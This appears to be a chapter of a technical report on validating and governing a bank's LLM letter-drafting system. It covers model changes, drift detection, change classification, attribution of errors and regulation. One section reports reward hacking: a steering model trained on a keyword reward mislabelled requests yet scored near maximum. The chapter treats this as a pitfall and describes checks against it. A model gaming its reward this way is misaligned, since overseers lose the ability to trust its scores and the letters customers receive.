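A bank that runs an open base model on its own servers may customise it with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of the large model's own. An adapter is more likely than written advice to break when the base model changes. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied phones that learn how their owners tag films. They copied each owner's adapter to a refreshed version of the same base model, with the same layers and vocabulary. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The adapter loaded without error, but it had been trained to adjust the old model's internal signals, and the refreshed model produced different ones.

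In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern like the one in the tax test. They trained a Llama model further on four kinds of text in turn and attached an old adapter to it at each stage. With the adapter, every updated model did worse than the original model had, but better than it did without one.

Chen and colleagues train a new adapter instead of copying the weights. The old model, with its adapter, first answers a set of stored questions. The phone then trains the new adapter until the new model gives similar answers, which doesn't require the owner's original tags. Across three changes of model generation, average accuracy stayed within two points of its old level, but 13% to 15% of the answers that had been right became wrong. With retraining on the original tags, 15% to 21% became wrong.

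The fictional bank can't train an adapter for a rented model, but it can use the same idea. While the old base model is still available, the bank can run the old combination on recorded messages and keep the drafts. It can then train its steering model to get similar drafts from the new base model. Specialists should correct the old drafts first, or training will preserve the old mistakes.

Token-level steering needs extra work when the base model's vocabulary changes. From Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, for example, the vocabulary grew from about 152,000 tokens to about 248,000. A bank that steers by adjusting token scores would have to match its small model's tokens to the large model's again and validate the new matching.

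### Noticing a silent change

In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks, at worst affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A bank needs a way to notice such a problem before its customers do.

#### Log-probability tracking

Some vendors return the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of each of the most likely next tokens. A token with a 50% chance has a log-probability of about −0.7, and one with a 10% chance has about −2.3. These values can reveal a small change in a model long before its text looks different.

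Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities. The numbers vary slightly from one request to the next even if the model stays the same, so the method compares averages from two periods:

S = average, over all tokens seen, of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

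Suppose three tokens average −0.7, −1.6 and −2.3 in the first period and −0.9, −1.3 and −2.4 in the second. The differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so S is 0.2. To find out whether chance could explain this, the software pools all the responses, then many times over splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If hardly any random split gives an S of 0.2 or more, the model has probably changed.

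In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single extra step of training in a model. Running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on the model's written answers.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. All but three were to models with open weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers may have missed smaller changes, including at OpenAI, because they tried to avoid false alarms. They counted a change only if S was far above its recent level and also above 1.0, which means that token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two declined to give details,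 though one of them said it makes changes regularly, and two did not reply.

The method's main limitation is that many endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. The method also can't show what caused a change. A new graphics processor, a security fix and a worse model could all trigger the same alarm, and the bank's letters might be as good as before the alarm or even better.

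#### Detection from text alone

Where a vendor returns only text, a bank can detect model changes by finding prompts for which the model gives two possible first words almost exactly the same probability. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. At the lowest temperature, the model sometimes returns one word and sometimes the other. After even a tiny change to the model, it usually returns the same word every time.

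Researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight. The provider's public log explained one of these changes. Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, and a customer who never read the log would have kept using the old name.

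Most of these endpoints were low-priced, so the share that changed may be higher than among a major vendor's main models. The method also needs a very low temperature, which a bank cannot set on the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API.

Both kinds of detector use meaningless prompts, so they can miss changes that affect only certain messages. If the vendor adjusted its safety classifiers and they began to block messages that mention despair over debt, the reply to a prompt such as "x" would stay the same. The detectors are cheap to run and can show when more tests are needed, but the absence of an alert doesn't justify skipping those tests.

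#### Fixed cases and live drafts

The bank should therefore also rerun a fixed set of its own messages, for example every week. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest grouping test cases by type of risk and setting a limit for each group. They tried this by hand with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Results for login and database tasks were stable across models, while results for tasks that required an exact output format varied much more, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

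One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. Chishti and colleagues took this as a sign of an unannounced change to the model, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could also explain it. The bank can avoid this uncertainty by running its fixed cases on perhaps 20 days around launch. If 15 to 25 of the 400 drafts were wrong on days with no known change, a later count of 24 is within the normal range, while a count of 40 is cause for alarm.

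Fixed cases can't reveal a new kind of message, so specialists should also grade a random sample of live drafts. This detects changes slowly. If they grade 50 drafts a week and the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, they will see about five wrong drafts a week instead of two or three, which could easily be chance. After four weeks the difference would be clearer, at about 20 wrong drafts instead of 10. A rise in live errors may also have nothing to do with either model, for example if a local employer closes and more customers write about two problems at once. If results on the fixed cases haven't changed, the messages are the more likely cause.

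Refusals, draft lengths and employees' corrections take almost no effort to track and can give an earlier hint of a change. A sudden rise in refusals, for instance, would point to the vendor's safety classifiers within a day.

### What insurers learned from catastrophe models

Insurers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many license catastrophe models from a few specialist firms to estimate losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. These models simulate thousands of possible disasters, estimate the damage to each insured building and calculate what the insurer would pay. If an insurer thinks a model leaves something out, such as the rise in builders' prices after a disaster, it adds its own adjustment.

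In 2011 one of the main vendors, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), released version 11 of its US hurricane model. RMS had concluded from recent storms and insurance claims that hurricanes stay strong further inland than its earlier version assumed. The new version changed the estimated losses for the same insured buildings, and the size of the change depended on where an insurer's customers lived. Some insurers saw little change, while others reported that their estimates had at least doubled, so they appeared to need much more capital or reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves).

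An update like this can also make an insurer's own adjustment wrong. Suppose an insurer believed that the old model underestimated inland damage, so it added 25% to the model's estimate of $100 million. The new version corrects the same weakness and gives $130 million. If the insurer keeps its adjustment, it will expect losses of $162.5 million, because it has corrected for inland damage twice.

A steering model can go wrong in the same way. If the old base model tended to leave out the sentence about interest, training may have taught the advisor to state that requirement three times. A new base model that follows instructions more closely might then warn a worried customer about interest in every paragraph of the letter. The advisor would not have changed, but it would be correcting for a weakness the new model doesn't have.

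Under Article 126 of Solvency II, the EU directive that governs insurers' capital, an insurer that uses a third party's model or data must still meet every standard for internal models, including validation and documentation. Article 115 requires an insurer to get its supervisor's approval before making a major change to its internal model. An insurer that uses a vendor's catastrophe model in its capital calculation therefore can't treat a large update to that model as routine maintenance.

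Insurers typically ran the software on their own computers, so they could keep using the old version while they compared it with the new one and worked out why the estimates differed. The fictional bank rents its base model, so it can do this only until the vendor retires the old version, and it can't do it at all if the vendor changes the model without notice.

### A procedure for the bank

The fictional bank can prepare for all three kinds of change with one procedure, and skip the steps that a particular change makes impossible.

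1. Detect the change. The bank's software checks the vendor's retirement dates every day, runs a change detector if the vendor's API allows it, and alerts the validators if refusals or corrections rise sharply.

2. Rerun the fixed cases. The validators send them through the base model alone and through the full combination, then compare the results with those from launch. They should also replay the advice recorded at launch, so that the steering model contributes exactly what it did then. If the base model has become worse with the same advice, the vendor's side is the cause.

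3. Run old and new side by side, if the vendor still serves the old version. Both versions draft replies to the same live messages, but employees see only the old version's drafts. The validators count the fixes and negative flips for each type of customer and read every flip. They need as many cases as they did before launch, which could mean about 780 for each type. Sixty days is very little time for this, so the bank should test promising new models as they come out, before it receives a retirement notice.

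4. Retrain or restrict. If the new combination fails, the bank can train its steering model against the new base model. Asawa and colleagues estimated that the 32,000 calls this might take would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model, which a bank can afford, but the work also takes time. Restricting the system is faster. On the day it finds a problem, the bank can send all messages from customers who don't qualify for a plan straight to an employee.

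5. Revalidate the new combination against the original pass marks. The approval should name the new base model, and the bank should repeat the comparison between advice and no advice, since the new model may no longer need the steering model.

6. Keep a fallback that works without the changed model. It could be a second vendor's model that the bank has already tested with its advisor, letters from ordinary software, or employees who write the replies themselves. If the fallback is an older base model, the bank must also keep the version of the steering model that it approved with it, because an advisor retrained for the new model may not suit the old one. The bank should switch to the fallback for a day every few months to check that it works and that the hardship team can handle the extra load. It should also record which combination drafted each letter, so that it can find the affected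 customers faster than Equifax notified its lenders.

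## When the institution changes the steering model

A vendor may replace a base model once or twice a year, but the fictional bank can change its steering model on any working day. It will often want to, because its hardship rules change and employees' corrections provide new training examples. The bank should decide in advance which changes require full validation and which only a quick test.

### What counts as a change

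At least six kinds of change can alter what customers read:

| Change | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A new training run with the same examples and reward | Different advice on rare cases, by chance |
| New data | 2,000 added messages that mention illness | Too many ordinary cases go to a specialist |
| New reward | Extra points for a warm tone | The advice stops mentioning interest |
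| Prompt template | "Consider the advice" becomes "follow the advice" | The base model repeats wrong advice |
| Steering strength | Token-level strength rises from 0.5 to 1 | The usual recommendation reverses |
| How often the model advises | Advice on 60% of messages instead of 20% | Advice spoils drafts that were already correct |

Retraining, new data and a new reward alter the steering model's weights. Staff can make the other changes in a template or a settings file, much as Two Sigma's modeller changed live parameters.

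An institution can easily overlook a change in how often its steering model gives advice. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardAdvisor, a 7-billion-parameter model that labels each request harmful or harmless and explains why. The explanation is added to the base model's prompt only when GuardAdvisor finds something to warn about. Suppose the bank's steering model also advises selectively, on 20% of messages, and its advice changes the outcome for one in ten of those drafts. The advice then changes the outcome for 2% of all drafts. If the bank extends advice to 60% of messages and the one-in-ten rate stays the same, the share rises to 6%, even though the steering model's weights haven't changed.

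### Why size is a poor guide

A software team could misjudge a change's effect by looking only at how much of a file it alters. Deleting "not" from "do not offer the plan after a missed payment" could reverse who gets an offer, while retraining might slightly alter nearly all 7 billion weights and leave most of the advice as it was. The base model receives the advice before it writes anything, so one changed line can alter a whole letter.

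Huang and colleagues trained several versions of GuardAdvisor from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They began with supervised examples, then added reinforcement learning that included harmless requests from datasets the first stage had not used. In the last version, they also balanced the categories of request.

| Training | Harmless requests, % correct | Harmful requests, % correct | Average |
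|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 69.0 | 97.8 | 83.4 |
| With one new harmless dataset | 75.2 | 96.0 | 85.6 |
| With seven new harmless datasets | 87.5 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| With balanced categories as well | 95.1 | 86.0 | 90.5 |

All four versions have the same number of weights. Going from one new dataset to seven raised the average score by only 0.3 points, but errors on harmful requests rose from about 4% to 16%. A validator who checked just the file size or the average score would have considered this a minor update.

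The size of the advisor doesn't predict its effect either. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, write advice for GPT-4o mini. On requests with typing errors and similar noise, the replies written with GPT-4o's advice beat the unadvised ones 39% of the time and lost 59% of the time. Replies written with advice from the small GuardAdvisor won 63% of the time and lost 34%.

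### Learning to satisfy the reward

A steering model learns whatever its reward measures. Suppose the bank gives a draft one point for each of the phrases "interest", "three months" and "credit bureaus". A draft that says "You will pay no interest for three months, and we will not tell the credit bureaus" would get full marks, even though both promises are false. The reward neither favours nor penalises false drafts, so the score can reach its maximum while the letters are still wrong.

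Huang and colleagues found this problem, known as reward gaming or reward hacking, when they scored GuardAdvisor by how many keywords its output shared with a reference answer. The model could label a request harmful, write an explanation of why it was harmless, and still score highly. The keyword reward neared its maximum of 1.0 within the first six training steps, even though the labels and explanations did not really agree in meaning.

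Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier reward with an AI judge that gives a point only if the output contains exactly one valid label, the label is correct, and the explanation agrees in meaning with both the label and the reference explanation. This reward was harder to satisfy, and they report that it tracked real improvements in consistency.

The comparison covers only those first six steps and reports the two rewards, not the accuracy of two finished models. It is good evidence that the keyword score quickly became useless as a measure of progress, but it doesn't show how much worse the final advisor would have been. Huang and colleagues also used an AI judge with similar criteria for their main accuracy tests, so part of the measured improvement may come from learning what such judges accept.

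Even a sound reward can be misleading. When the harmless requests in reinforcement learning resembled those from the supervised stage, GuardAdvisor reached a nearly perfect training reward but became less accurate on harmless test requests. The remedy was to use the new datasets in the table.

#### What to check in the reward

Validators should test the reward before anyone trains with it. They can write pairs of drafts that share the same keywords, one true and one false, and check that the false one scores lower. They should also compare the reward with the pass marks for the finished letters. If the bank allows no offers to customers who don't qualify, but the reward deducts only one point out of ten for such an offer, the steering model could earn that point back with a warm tone.

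During training, the bank should save several versions of the steering model and have specialists grade drafts from each, using messages that weren't in the training data. If the reward climbs from 0.7 to 0.95 while the specialists' grades stay at 88%, the model is learning to raise its score without improving the drafts. Validators should also read the highest-scoring drafts, where this problem is most likely to appear. If an AI judge provides the reward, a replacement judge counts as a new reward even if the written criteria stay the same.

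### How the EU classifies changes to credit models

An EU bank that has its supervisor's permission to calculate its capital requirement with its own credit models might be tempted to alter one to lower the requirement. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), it must therefore put every change into one of three classes:

| Class | Numerical threshold | What the bank must do |
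|---|---|---|
| Material | Risk-weighted assets for credit fall by 1.5% across the whole banking group, or by 15% in the portfolio the model covers | Get permission |
| Notice before | They fall by 5% in the portfolio the model covers | Tell the supervisor at least two months ahead |
| Notice after | Any other change | Report it at least once a year |

Suppose a banking group has €100 billion of these risk-weighted assets, and one model covers a portfolio with €8 billion of them. If a change to the model cuts the €8 billion by €1 billion, the group's total falls by 1% and the portfolio's by 12.5%, so the bank must give two months' notice. A cut of €1.3 billion would be 16.25% of the portfolio's total, and the bank would need permission.

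The regulation also lists changes that belong in a higher class whatever their numerical effect. A bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones, and if it is unsure of a change's class, it must choose the highest that might apply.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts technical rules for EU banks. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would keep the 1.5%, 15% and 5% thresholds but shorten the list of changes that always need permission. The European Commission appears not to have adopted the draft as of early December.

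The draft also makes the ban on splitting changes more precise. Changes made at the same time would count as one, as would changes of the same nature made at different times. Banks could still split a change that takes more than a year to introduce if they notify the supervisor of a plan for the phases.

Another proposal would require a bank to tell its supervisor before removing a validation test or lowering its pass mark, but would let it report a stricter test afterwards. A similar approach would suit the fictional bank's grading rules. Its validators could tighten a rule immediately but would need outside approval to relax one.

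### A measure for letters

Retraining the steering model has no direct effect on the bank's capital requirement, so the bank needs another way to measure the change. A natural choice is the share of test cases whose outcome changes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed language models, propose this for comparing consecutive versions of a system:

drift = cases whose outcome differs between the two versions / all test cases

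The EBA draft contains a similar ratio for changes to the definition of a loan in default. A bank would add the number of loans that newly count as in default to the number that no longer do, then divide by the number in default before the change. If 1,000 loans were in default and a new definition added 40 and removed 40, the total would stay the same but the ratio would be 8%. This ratio suits letters better than the capital thresholds, which count only decreases, so they can miss changes that offset each other.

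The result depends on what counts as an outcome. Abbas and colleagues use broad outcomes, such as whether the system answers or passes the request to a person, and warn that their measure misses changes in an answer's content. For the payment letters, the bank could record the amount, whether the draft offers a plan, what it says about interest and whether it refers the customer to a specialist, and count a case as changed if any of these differed.

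Drift includes improvements as well as mistakes, while the harm measure used before launch counts only the cases that got worse. Validators can therefore use drift to choose which drafts to read, but not to decide whether to approve the update. As before launch, they can run the same version twice to see how much of the drift is due to chance.

Drift, like accuracy, needs a separate figure for each type of customer, because a change that affects 3% of all messages could affect 30% of the messages from a group that sends 10% of them.

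A numerical limit is not enough on its own. The EBA estimated that using only the numerical thresholds would have cut the number of changes classed as material in recent years by about 70%. It considered that reduction unwarranted, partly because the effect of a fundamental change may appear only at another stage of the business cycle. Similarly, a new reward might alter few of today's test drafts but many more in a recession, when customers write about several missed payments at once. The fictional bank should therefore require full validation for any new reward or new kind of training data, however low the drift.

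### Five small updates

Suppose the bank allows an update without full validation if it changes no more than 3% of outcomes. Over five months, the team makes five updates, each of which changes 20 of the 1,000 test messages, or 2%. All five pass. If each update affects different messages, the results are:

| Update | Change from the previous version | Change from the last fully validated version |
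|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 2% |
| Second | 2% | 4% |
| Third | 2% | 6% |
| Fourth | 2% | 8% |
| Fifth | 2% | 10% |

By the fifth update, up to 100 messages, or 10%, could have a different outcome from the one the validators approved, even though no single test has shown more than 20 changes. The total is lower if later updates affect the same messages or reverse earlier changes. The bank can find the actual figure only by comparing the newest version with the last fully validated one. That comparison could have shown changes above the 3% limit as early as the second update.

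The ban on splitting changes doesn't fully solve this problem, because a team can make five unrelated changes in good faith. Even the EU's capital thresholds leave a gap. If a bank made five changes that each lowered a portfolio's risk-weighted assets by 4%, each would fall below the 5% threshold for advance notice. Together they would lower those assets by 18.5% (1 − 0.96⁵), which is more than the 15% that makes a single change material. Under the EBA's draft, the bank would have to combine changes of the same nature, but not different changes made at different times. The supervisor would still learn of them through the yearly reports and could then intervene.

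The fictional bank owns the steering model, so it can easily keep the old version for comparison. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. To isolate the effect of its own changes, the bank should run the old and new steering models with the same current base model. It should reset the starting point only through a full validation. Even then, it should keep the original pass marks, because standards could otherwise slip a little at each reset.

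The team may also become so familiar with the 1,000 fixed messages that it chooses updates that happen to leave the results on those messages unchanged. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend testing each update on both a fixed set of messages and a fresh one.

### Pre-approved ranges or full review?

Validators can approve a range of changes in advance instead of reviewing every update in full. They might allow any steering strength between 0.4 and 0.6, or monthly retraining on new messages of the same kind with the same reward. The team could then release an update within the range once it passed an automated test.

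Checking a routine update would take much less grading by hand than the full test described earlier, which produced 11,700 drafts for one type of case, or 390 hours of grading. Software could compare the outcomes on 1,000 fixed messages, and specialists would read only the drafts that changed. If 20 drafts changed, reading the old and new versions at two minutes per draft would take 80 minutes.

Full review also keeps a faulty version in use for longer. Suppose the steering model's mistakes lead to 40 wrong letters a week. During a six-week review of the correction, 240 more would go out, whereas a one-day check would prevent most of them. If the update only made the letters sound friendlier, a six-week delay would do little harm. A quick check is therefore much easier to justify for corrections than for improvements.

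European banks that responded to the EBA's consultation said approval of a material change to a model had sometimes taken several years, and the EBA accepted that delays had held up fixes for known faults. According to CeFPro Connect, the ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and first-time approvals or material changes prompted about 90% of them.

In March, the ECB (2026) announced that it would review changes to banks' internal models after they are introduced instead of before, subject to safeguards. Since 1 October, banks have been able to introduce a material change shortly after submitting a complete application, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026) explains. After two months, it is too early to tell whether banks will put more faulty models into use as a result.

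The fictional bank has a better case for reviewing some changes after making them, because it can restore the previous steering model within minutes. But it cannot recall letters that customers have already read, so reviewing afterwards suits small, reversible changes.

The safety of a pre-approved range depends on how well it was tested. A steering strength of 0.6 might work with the old template and fail with a new one that gives the small model more influence. Validators should test every combination of the minimum and maximum settings (eight combinations for three settings), as well as values just outside the range. New rewards, new kinds of data and any update that exceeds the cumulative limit should still get a full review.

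The team that built an update should not decide which route it takes. Under the EBA's draft, someone independent within the bank must review how the bank has classified a change. The fictional bank's validators could do this in a few minutes for most updates and choose full review when they are unsure.

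## Who answers for the result

Suppose the fictional bank moves to a new base model in the same week it releases a retrained steering model. A month later, specialists find that 9% of drafts are wrong, up from 2% before the changes. The bank wants to know which model caused the rise, while its customers want correct letters and compensation. Under US rules, the bank's responsibility to them doesn't depend on which model was at fault.

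### Replaying the cases

The validators can look for the cause by replaying 1,000 recorded messages, each with the account record as it stood at the time, through all four pairings of old and new models.

| Share of drafts wrong | Old steering model | New steering model |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 2% | 3% |
| New base model | 5% | 9% |

The new base model adds 3 percentage points by itself, and the new steering model adds 1. If the two effects were separate, failures would rise by 4 points, but they rise by 7. The remaining 3 points belong to the pairing:

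pairing effect = 9 − 5 − 3 + 2 = 3 points

This could happen if the bank retrained its steering model against the old base model, which used the account record to fill gaps in the advice. The steering model would then have learned to write shorter advice. The new base model follows advice more closely, so it would leave out whatever the advice omits.

If neither change repaired any drafts, the 90 wrong drafts per 1,000 divide as follows:

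| When the draft is wrong | Drafts per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| With all four pairings | 20 |
| Whenever the base model is new | 30 |
| Whenever the steering model is new | 10 |
| Only when both are new | 30 |

Restoring the old base model would fix 60 drafts, and restoring the old steering model would fix 40. The bank can restore its own steering model within minutes, so it might do that first even though the base model accounts for more of the failures.

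Drafts vary from run to run, so the validators should repeat each case several times before they assign a customer's letter to one of these groups. They also need enough cases to measure the pairing effect, because its estimate combines the errors of four measurements. With 1,000 separate messages for each pairing, the margin of error on the 3-point effect would be about 2.6 points. Using the same 1,000 messages for every pairing reduces it to about 1.1 points in this example.

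The bank could have avoided much of this work by changing one model at a time. Payzun and colleagues advise institutions to treat a move to a new base model as a controlled change and to retest previously accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios.

### Dividing the rise between the models

The amount that each model seems to add depends on which one the validators swap first.

| Order of the swap | Added by the base model | Added by the steering model |
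|---|---|---|
| Base model first | 3 points (2% to 5%) | 4 points (5% to 9%) |
| Steering model first | 6 points (3% to 9%) | 1 point (2% to 3%) |
| Average of the two orders | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its contributors. They add up to the full 7 points and don't depend on the order. With two models, each one's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half of the pairing effect.

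Thirty of the drafts are wrong only when both models are new. The bank can truthfully say that they would have been right with the old base model, and the vendor that they would have been right with the old steering model. Assigning 15 to each side is a convention, because the replay provides no basis for that split.

Causing an error is also different from being at fault for it. The vendor may have announced the new model months earlier, described how it behaves and kept the old one available. If the bank then released the new pair without testing it, the bank is at fault for the whole rise, even though the Shapley value assigns 4.5 of the 7 points to the base model. If the vendor had changed the model without notice, the bank would have had no chance to test the pair first. The split also leaves out the 20 drafts that were wrong before either change. The bank accepted that failure rate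 when it approved the old combination.

### What to log

Replay works only if the bank has kept the right records and can connect them. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a live system in which AI agents checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged the agents' actions, but nobody could trace them to the resulting decisions. An internal audit found this gap, which security testing had missed. Guda and colleagues concluded that such a system should record what passes between components, and that one case number should be enough to reconstruct a decision. They report on a single deployment, so the frequency of the problem elsewhere is unknown.

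For the payment letters, the bank would store these records under one case number:

| Record | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The customer's message and the account record as the software read it | A rerun uses today's record, which may show a later missed payment |
| The steering model's version, settings and advice | Validators can't keep the advice the same while they swap the base model |
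| The full prompt and the template's version | A template edit looks like a change in one of the models |
| The base model's name and settings, the time, and any identifier the vendor returns | The bank can't match a vendor's incident to the letters it affected |
| The draft, the employee's corrections and the letter sent | The bank can't tell which errors reached the customer |
| Who approved each version, and when | Nobody can establish who released the pair |

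At 20 kilobytes per case, a year's log of 50,000 letters would take up only one gigabyte. Privacy is a bigger concern than storage, because the log contains messages from people in financial difficulty. The bank should restrict who can read the log and set a date for deleting each record.

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose that an independent component should be able to replay a financial decision from its stored inputs. Their prototype applies fixed rules without calling a live language model, so the same inputs always give the same decision. The bank can't expect that from its letters. Its replay can show how often a pairing fails but may not reproduce the exact letter a customer received.

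Even with a perfect log, a bank can't run new tests on a base model that the vendor has retired. Suppose the vendor retires the old base model before the bank investigates. The bank still has the old pairing's drafts, which failed 2% of the time, and it can still measure the 5% failure rate of the new base model with the old steering model and the 9% rate of the two new models together. But it can't measure the 3% rate of the old base model with the new steering model. Without that figure, it would see the base model add 3 points and the steering model add 4, and might wrongly conclude that its own model was the main cause. The validators should therefore run all four pairings while the vendor still serves both base models.

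### The bank's duty under US rules

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) states that using another company's services "does not diminish or remove" a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law, including consumer protection laws such as the bans on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. A letter that wrongly promises a customer that interest will stop could raise an issue under those bans, and the bank could not defend itself by blaming the vendor.

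The guidance covers every kind of business arrangement, so it applies to a rented base model even though SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. It doesn't have the force of law, as the agencies emphasise. The bank's legal duties come from consumer protection law and its contracts with customers. The agencies are now proposing to change the guidance, but those duties would remain if they did.

Banks can adjust their oversight to the risk. The agencies expect more oversight of critical activities, such as those that could have a significant impact on customers. Letters about payment difficulties might count as critical even if the loans are a tiny part of the bank's business.

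### The TSB case

In the UK, a regulator can also hold an individual manager responsible. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts from systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform built and operated by SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile, telephone and branch banking all had serious failures. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the problems affected all of TSB's branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority together fined it £48.65 million.

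In April 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The fine would have been £116,600 without a 30% discount for settling. The Stack reports that he was the first chief information officer fined under the UK's 2016 regime for senior managers.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes the evidence that Abarca relied on. On 5 April 2018, SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and parts of the letter described what SABIS expected to happen. SABIS also relied on its suppliers' confirmations, some of which contained caveats. Abarca assured the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready, but the board's papers did not include the letter. He had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' confirmations. TSB had not formally reassessed SABIS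 after problems with earlier, smaller releases.

The PRA fined Abarca for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee the supplier, SABIS. It found that his failings had contributed to the disruption, although the technical causes were mainly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA's outsourcing rules applied in full even though SABIS belonged to the same corporate group as TSB and Abarca had previously run SABIS's Spanish company.

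A bank could make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose a vendor announces that its new model follows instructions more reliably. That claim is based on the vendor's own tests, which did not include the bank's steering model. Before approving the switch, the responsible executive should read the test results for the two models together and the vendor's full statement, including its caveats. The bank's own tests matter even more because a large AI vendor may give it less information than TSB could have demanded from SABIS.

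### Roles under the EU AI Act

Suppose the bank opens a branch in the EU, where the AI Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act also distinguishes a model from a system built on it, so the vendor is the provider of the base model, and the bank is probably both the provider and the deployer of the letter-writing system.

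According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the vendor must provide documentation to companies that build on its model. The documentation must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data, and the vendor must keep it up to date. An EU bank can therefore expect information that the fictional bank has so far had to request as a favour.

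#### Does steering make the bank a model provider?

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

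If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, it uses a third of a standard threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

The bank's training used far less computation than either threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the 32,000 training attempts described earlier averaged 1,000 tokens each, training the 7-billion-parameter steering model would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations (6 × 7 billion × 32 million). The higher threshold is about 2.5 million times as large. The lower threshold, which would apply if the bank built its steering model from an open general-purpose model, is about 25,000 times as large.

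Text steering also leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The European Commission notes that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. On that reasoning, a bank that sends advice in a prompt uses the base model without modifying it.

It makes more sense to treat the steered combination as a new system than as a new model, because the vendor's model stays the same for every other customer. There is still a case for calling it a new model. The underlying test is a modification's effect, and computation is only an indicator of that effect. Token-level steering can change a model's behaviour a great deal with little training, as the Llama 2 experiments showed. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

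#### Responsibility for a change of purpose

A bank can take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system without changing the model. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that connects to a general-purpose system through an API and uses a prompt template to rank job applicants. The new purpose alone makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

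Assessing people's creditworthiness is another high-risk use. The payment letters probably fall outside it as long as fixed rules decide who qualifies for a plan and the models only explain the result. If the bank used the two models together to judge whether a customer could afford a plan, the system would be much closer to credit assessment. Splitting the work between two models might not keep the system out of the high-risk category. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also cover interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

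Schnurr also describes a legal problem that resembles the pairing effect. In a hypothetical hospital, one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide when to alert staff afterwards. The first system's provider releases an improved version, which its approved plan for changes allows. The alert system then receives scores unlike those it was validated on and may perform worse, although neither system has undergone a "substantial modification". Schnurr leaves open how the companies should divide responsibility. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies with an interest in the answer, including Apple and Microsoft.

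The European Commission planned to publish guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the AI supply chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In June, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming.

#### When the duties apply

The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. These are the dates most relevant to a steered system:

| Duties | Application date |
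|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

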